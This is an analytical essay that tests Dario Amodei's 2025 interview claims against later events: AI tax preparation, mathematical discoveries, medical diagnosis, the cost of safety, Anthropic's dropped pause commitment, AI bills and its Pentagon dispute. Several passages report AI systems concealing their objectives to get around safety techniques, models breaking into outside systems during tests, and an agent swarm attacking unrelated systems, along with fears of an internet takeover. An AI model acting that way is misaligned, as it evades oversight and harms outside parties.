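Patel had set a harder test than the one Collison described. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and sending the form to the tax authority. Amodei could therefore be right about Collison's version even if Patel was also right.

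Money reported in February 2026 that Intuit had tested the leading models and found them too unreliable for tax preparation. Intuit sells the tax software TurboTax, so it had an interest in that result. By April, the AI company Perplexity was offering an agent that could prepare returns or check professionally prepared ones, according to PYMNTS. The Professions Cloud's *AI Now Prepares the Return* (2026) described three products, launched by October, that prepare returns for accountants to review.

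One of them, from Thomson Reuters, gathers the documents and fully prepares simple personal returns, but more complicated ones still need some manual work. The company's existing tax software does the calculations, which removes one source of mistakes. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test from the summer of the interview, required models to do the calculations themselves. Amodei's forecast, which runs to the end of 2027, has nearly come true for simple returns, but an accountant still reviews them, so nobody is yet relying on the AI alone.

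His forecast of a country of geniuses is harder to judge. It covers August 2026 to August 2028, and he presented it as a bet. In February 2026 he told Patel that he was 90% confident AI would reach this point within ten years, and that one to three years was more like a 50/50 hunch. Anthropic had described such AI as able to match Nobel Prize winners intellectually, use the same computer interfaces as human workers and interact with the physical world. Amodei's informal test was that everyone in Washington would know when it had arrived.

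AI has met part of that description in mathematics, but much less clearly in ordinary professional work, where the best system on the *Continual Learning Exam* failed about a quarter of the assignments it attempted. Amodei thought that even if the country of geniuses arrived on time, trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to follow, or possibly up to five. Curing diseases would also take time, because companies would still have to manufacture new drugs and get them approved.

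### Discoveries, diagnoses and strange mistakes

Amodei rejected the claim that AI could not make discoveries. He said that someone who steadies a wobbly table by putting a coaster under one leg has had a new idea, and that a Nobel Prize-winning discovery differs only in degree. When Collison joked that AI models don't get their names on papers, Amodei agreed.

Both parts of that exchange look different after 2026. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Anthropic now lists Claude as an author on mathematics papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), though thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration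 that says only humans should get credit.

These results settle the practical question in Amodei's favor. They leave open whether AI will do as well in fields where discoveries are harder to check than proofs, the one doubt he had admitted to Patel. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that the real goal of mathematics is understanding.

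Amodei said that Claude had diagnosed a problem in his own family that doctors had missed, and that Nobel Prize-winning biologists had told him they would trust only the top 1% of doctors over a language model. He said that doctors are busy and that much of diagnosis is matching patterns and combining many facts.

Microsoft AI tested something close to this in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The study strongly supports Amodei's view of diagnosis, but it compared AI with the average performance of generalists, not with the top 1% of doctors. The simulation also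 left out much of a doctor's work, including physical examination.

Amodei expected models to make fewer mistakes than people, but stranger ones. A customer service agent who slurs his words has probably been drinking, so the caller knows not to trust him. A model sounds just as fluent when it is wrong. Amodei said that customers would have to get used to this, but that may not be enough. Suppose a human agent makes a mistake on 5% of calls and a model on 1%. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten of the human's mistakes and none of the model's, mistakes go uncorrected on 0.5% of the human's calls and 1% of the model's.

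Kelly and colleagues at Google found many such mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, including on slightly different versions of the same question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in normal use. But it supports Amodei's point that a model can beat experts at difficult work and still make mistakes that few people would.

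### Building products for better models

Amodei concluded that companies should design "AGI-pilled" products, which become more useful as AI improves. He warned against building a product that only makes up for the weaknesses of the current Claude, because the next version may not have them. He also saw little sense in spending six months developing something in isolation. Anthropic preferred to give employees a new model before its release, let them build things with it, and see what caught on.

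Collison complained that people still typed into text boxes, much as they had on the terminals of the 1970s. Amodei agreed that this was a problem and compared AI products to early websites that imitated physical rooms. He was more concerned about how people would supervise agents. An agent that is usually right should need little attention, but when it makes a mistake, someone may have to study what it did. It will also do far more than anyone has time to read, and checking everything may take longer than doing the work oneself. Amodei knew of no product that handled this.

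Companies have since started to work on it. Thomson Reuters shows accountants how each of its AI agents reasoned through a tax return before they sign off on it. That makes a single return easier to check, but a firm with thousands of returns still has to decide how closely to look at each.

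## How did Amodei weigh AI's dangers against the cost of slowing it down?

If AI can cure diseases and transform the economy within a few years, any delay is harmful. Amodei had talked of AI producing economic growth of 10% a year, so near the end of the interview Collison asked whether the biggest risk was that governments would regulate it slightly wrong and people would miss out on the benefits.

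Amodei said he understood the harm of delay, because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. But he also thought AI could destabilize society or threaten civilization, and he didn't want to take chances with dangers of that size. He wasn't asking for a pause, which he considered impossible. Rival countries would keep building AI, and investors with trillions of dollars at stake opposed even his mild proposals. He wanted safety measures that slowed AI only a little or not at all. If the economy grew by 9% a year instead of 10%, he said on Cheeky Pint, the difference could "buy insurance against all of these risks".

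### What the insurance would cost

After ten years, an economy growing at 10% a year is 2.59 times its original size, and one growing at 9% is 2.37 times. The slower economy is about 9% smaller and takes about 13 more months to reach 2.59 times. Its total output over the decade is lower by roughly one year of output at the starting size.

Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. If a disaster would leave nothing, growth rates would be equal after the first ten years, and only the size of the economy mattered, slowing down would have to cut a 25% risk to below about 18%, or a 10% risk to below about 1.4%, to be worthwhile. This is a demanding test, because people who are already more than twice as rich would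 value the last 9% of their income far less than their lives.

Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI, made a stronger version of the case in a 2014 essay, *On Progress and Prosperity*. He argued that material progress must eventually reach a limit, so faster growth now does little for people in the distant future, who will live near that limit either way. A catastrophe could prevent them from ever living. But the argument only works for someone who cares about distant generations roughly as much as about people alive today, including a patient who would die 13 months before a cure arrives.

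The 10% figure came from Amodei, who in May 2025 described to Axios a possible future in which cancer was cured, the economy grew by 10% a year and 20% of people had no jobs. The US economy is not growing nearly that fast. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the government's revised estimate of 25 November 2026 put growth in that year's third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%. Slower growth also makes the insurance more expensive. An economy that grew at 3.3% instead of 4.3% would be almost three years behind after a decade.

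Amodei gave no evidence that safety would cost only one percentage point. The best evidence that the cost would be low came from his own company. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic (2026) later described their cost as reasonable. It also warned that a single company might be unable to put stronger safeguards in place, citing a report by the research organization RAND, which found that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

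The insurance also has to work. In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure whether they were safe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that four Anthropic models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so Amodei's insurance has to prevent the disaster rather than pay for it afterwards.

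### The case against a pause

Amodei's comparison also depends on everyone slowing down together. If one company or country slows down alone, it gives up the benefits of moving faster while its rivals keep creating much of the danger. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that countries could never agree to stop. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process to verify what AI developers are doing, based on decades of arms control between countries that didn't trust each other. Verifying an AI agreement could be harder because software is easy to copy and hide, but Amodei didn't discuss this with Collison.

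His point about invested capital has become stronger since the interview, partly because of Anthropic. The company has answered to public shareholders since it listed its shares in November 2026, and during a pause it would have to keep paying for computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Calling a pause impossible also fits badly with *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023. It said that in a pessimistic scenario, where nobody can make very advanced AI safe, Anthropic's role would be to warn the world so that it could prevent anyone from building such AI. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, Anthropic might support halting AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic added that it should act as if it might be in one of these scenarios unless it had enough evidence otherwise. It is hard to argue that Anthropic had such evidence by August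 2025.

The best reply is that the 2023 text described what Anthropic would do if the evidence became bad enough, while Amodei was judging what was feasible in 2025. He could consistently believe that a halt might one day be right and that nobody could bring one about now. But if a halt will always be impossible, sounding the alarm would achieve little in the situation Anthropic had planned it for.

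### From a promise to pause to a call to slow down

When Amodei spoke to Collison, Anthropic still had its own pause commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The original 2023 version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that this "implicitly" required Anthropic to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures.

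Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, a month after Amodei had published an essay warning that AI could cause civilization-level damage. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that US politics had turned against regulation, and that it couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense for the company to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

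The change brought Anthropic's policy into line with what Amodei had told Collison about rivals, but it also removed the clearest test of whether the company would ever stop. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety goals, grade itself on them, and release risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review. In a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Publishing more information was a poor substitute for people who had trusted Anthropic because they believed the policy was binding.

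By September 2026, Amodei wanted more than a small reduction in growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. Two things had changed his mind. First, since about that summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

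He still didn't want to stop training models. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that by 2026 models had become a "gold mine" for safety research, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had given Collison a different objection, saying only that a pause was impossible. The economic cost would be similar, though. At 10% growth, a one-year delay leaves the economy about 9% smaller than it would have been, and so does a decade of growing at 9% instead of 10%.

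His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own, and it has since started working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would take the other steps only if the rest of the industry did. He also noticed that Anthropic had told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei had just said companies should pursue very carefully, "if at all". The two statements are compatible if a rule slows every company, but without one, Anthropic by its own account needs to pursue something its chief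 executive considers dangerous.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still thought that pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade the company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic was still racing toward superintelligence, which encouraged others to race too, and that its safety standards were far too low to justify doing so.

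### California's laws

Collison reminded Amodei that he had said he would be really worried if December 2025 arrived without an AI law. Collison was paraphrasing what Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024, that he would worry if 2025 ended and nobody had done anything. In response, Amodei pointed to SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature.

Amodei had been ambivalent about an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks. He thought the first version was too prescriptive for a technology that changed so quickly. If the required tests came to look stupid, he thought, companies would follow the letter of the law and stop taking safety regulation seriously. Anthropic proposed changes and was satisfied with the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

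Amodei preferred SB 53 because it focused on transparency. It required large developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. He said some companies didn't disclose their safety practices, and nobody could tell whether those that did were telling the truth. Transparency rules don't go out of date as quickly as a list of tests, but a company can obey them by publishing a weak safety plan and following it.

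California met Amodei's deadline three months early when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, but Congress missed it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed which employees the law protected. Employees are among the few people who can tell whether a company's disclosures are true, so the change weakened the law on the problem Amodei cared about most.

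### Anthropic's federal bill

In June 2026, Amodei asked for much more than transparency. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of his essay on AI policy, describes a system modeled on US aviation regulation. Outside evaluators would have to test the largest models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block unsafe releases.

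On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

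Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's evaluators would not need a license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not from leaving it available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and give the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later.

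Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better rules for companies' security and for models that escape their developers' control. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft, saying that it translated the June proposals for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would accept. The requirement that a danger be imminent is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument, since people buy insurance before a fire starts and he feared that AI would advance too quickly for anyone to react in time.

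Amodei has since moved away from the draft. In his November essay, he wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. In December, he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the draft in a form that looked like a complete bill and that its terms for overriding state law were too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation.

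Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company trying to protect itself from a hostile government. By then, Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for eight months.

### The defense contract

In August 2025, Amodei cited Anthropic's defense work as evidence that it chose projects for their value. Some people had accused the company of selling out over its contract with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, worth up to $200 million. He said the opposite was true, because earning the same amount from a coding startup would have taken a tenth of the effort. He said Anthropic wanted to help defend democracies, but "within bounds", and he was deeply concerned that the government might abuse its power at home.

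Those bounds became the subject of the dispute. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the dates. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

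Nolan reported that President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In August, a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain decision by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favored the government.

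The refusal is good evidence that Amodei meant what he had said about bounds. One of the two limits concerned the domestic abuse of AI he had mentioned to Collison, and Anthropic kept it when the government threatened to punish the company. The $200 million contract was a small loss, about 1.4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue that month. Anthropic may lose more from customers who hesitate to buy from a company the government has called a security risk, a danger it listed in its S-1.

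Hegseth made his demand on the same day that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Within two days, the company had decided that it could risk defying the government alone but not slowing down alone. This may be because refusing some uses of Claude lost Anthropic a customer, while a pause could have meant losing its place at the frontier.

### Commercial pressure

Amodei told Collison that he started Anthropic because of how he had seen other AI companies run, not out of an interest in business. He worried that the people in charge and their motives were "maybe not the best ones". He hoped that one company that stuck to a short list of principles as well as it could would influence the rest. He now calls this a "race to the top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become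 much more interested in the practice.

Some safety practices have spread this way. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. But Amodei acknowledged that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that has to stay near the front to do good has a reason to put off anything that would make it fall behind.

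He told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. Although he had been willing to give up a tenth of the economy's growth for safety, he was trying to keep all of Anthropic's. Later that year, the company warned investors that competition might make its models' abilities advance faster than its safety measures.

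Anthropic's legal structure is meant to limit this pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic says a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. But Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which leaves much of the decision about when safety is worth the money to people who own its shares.
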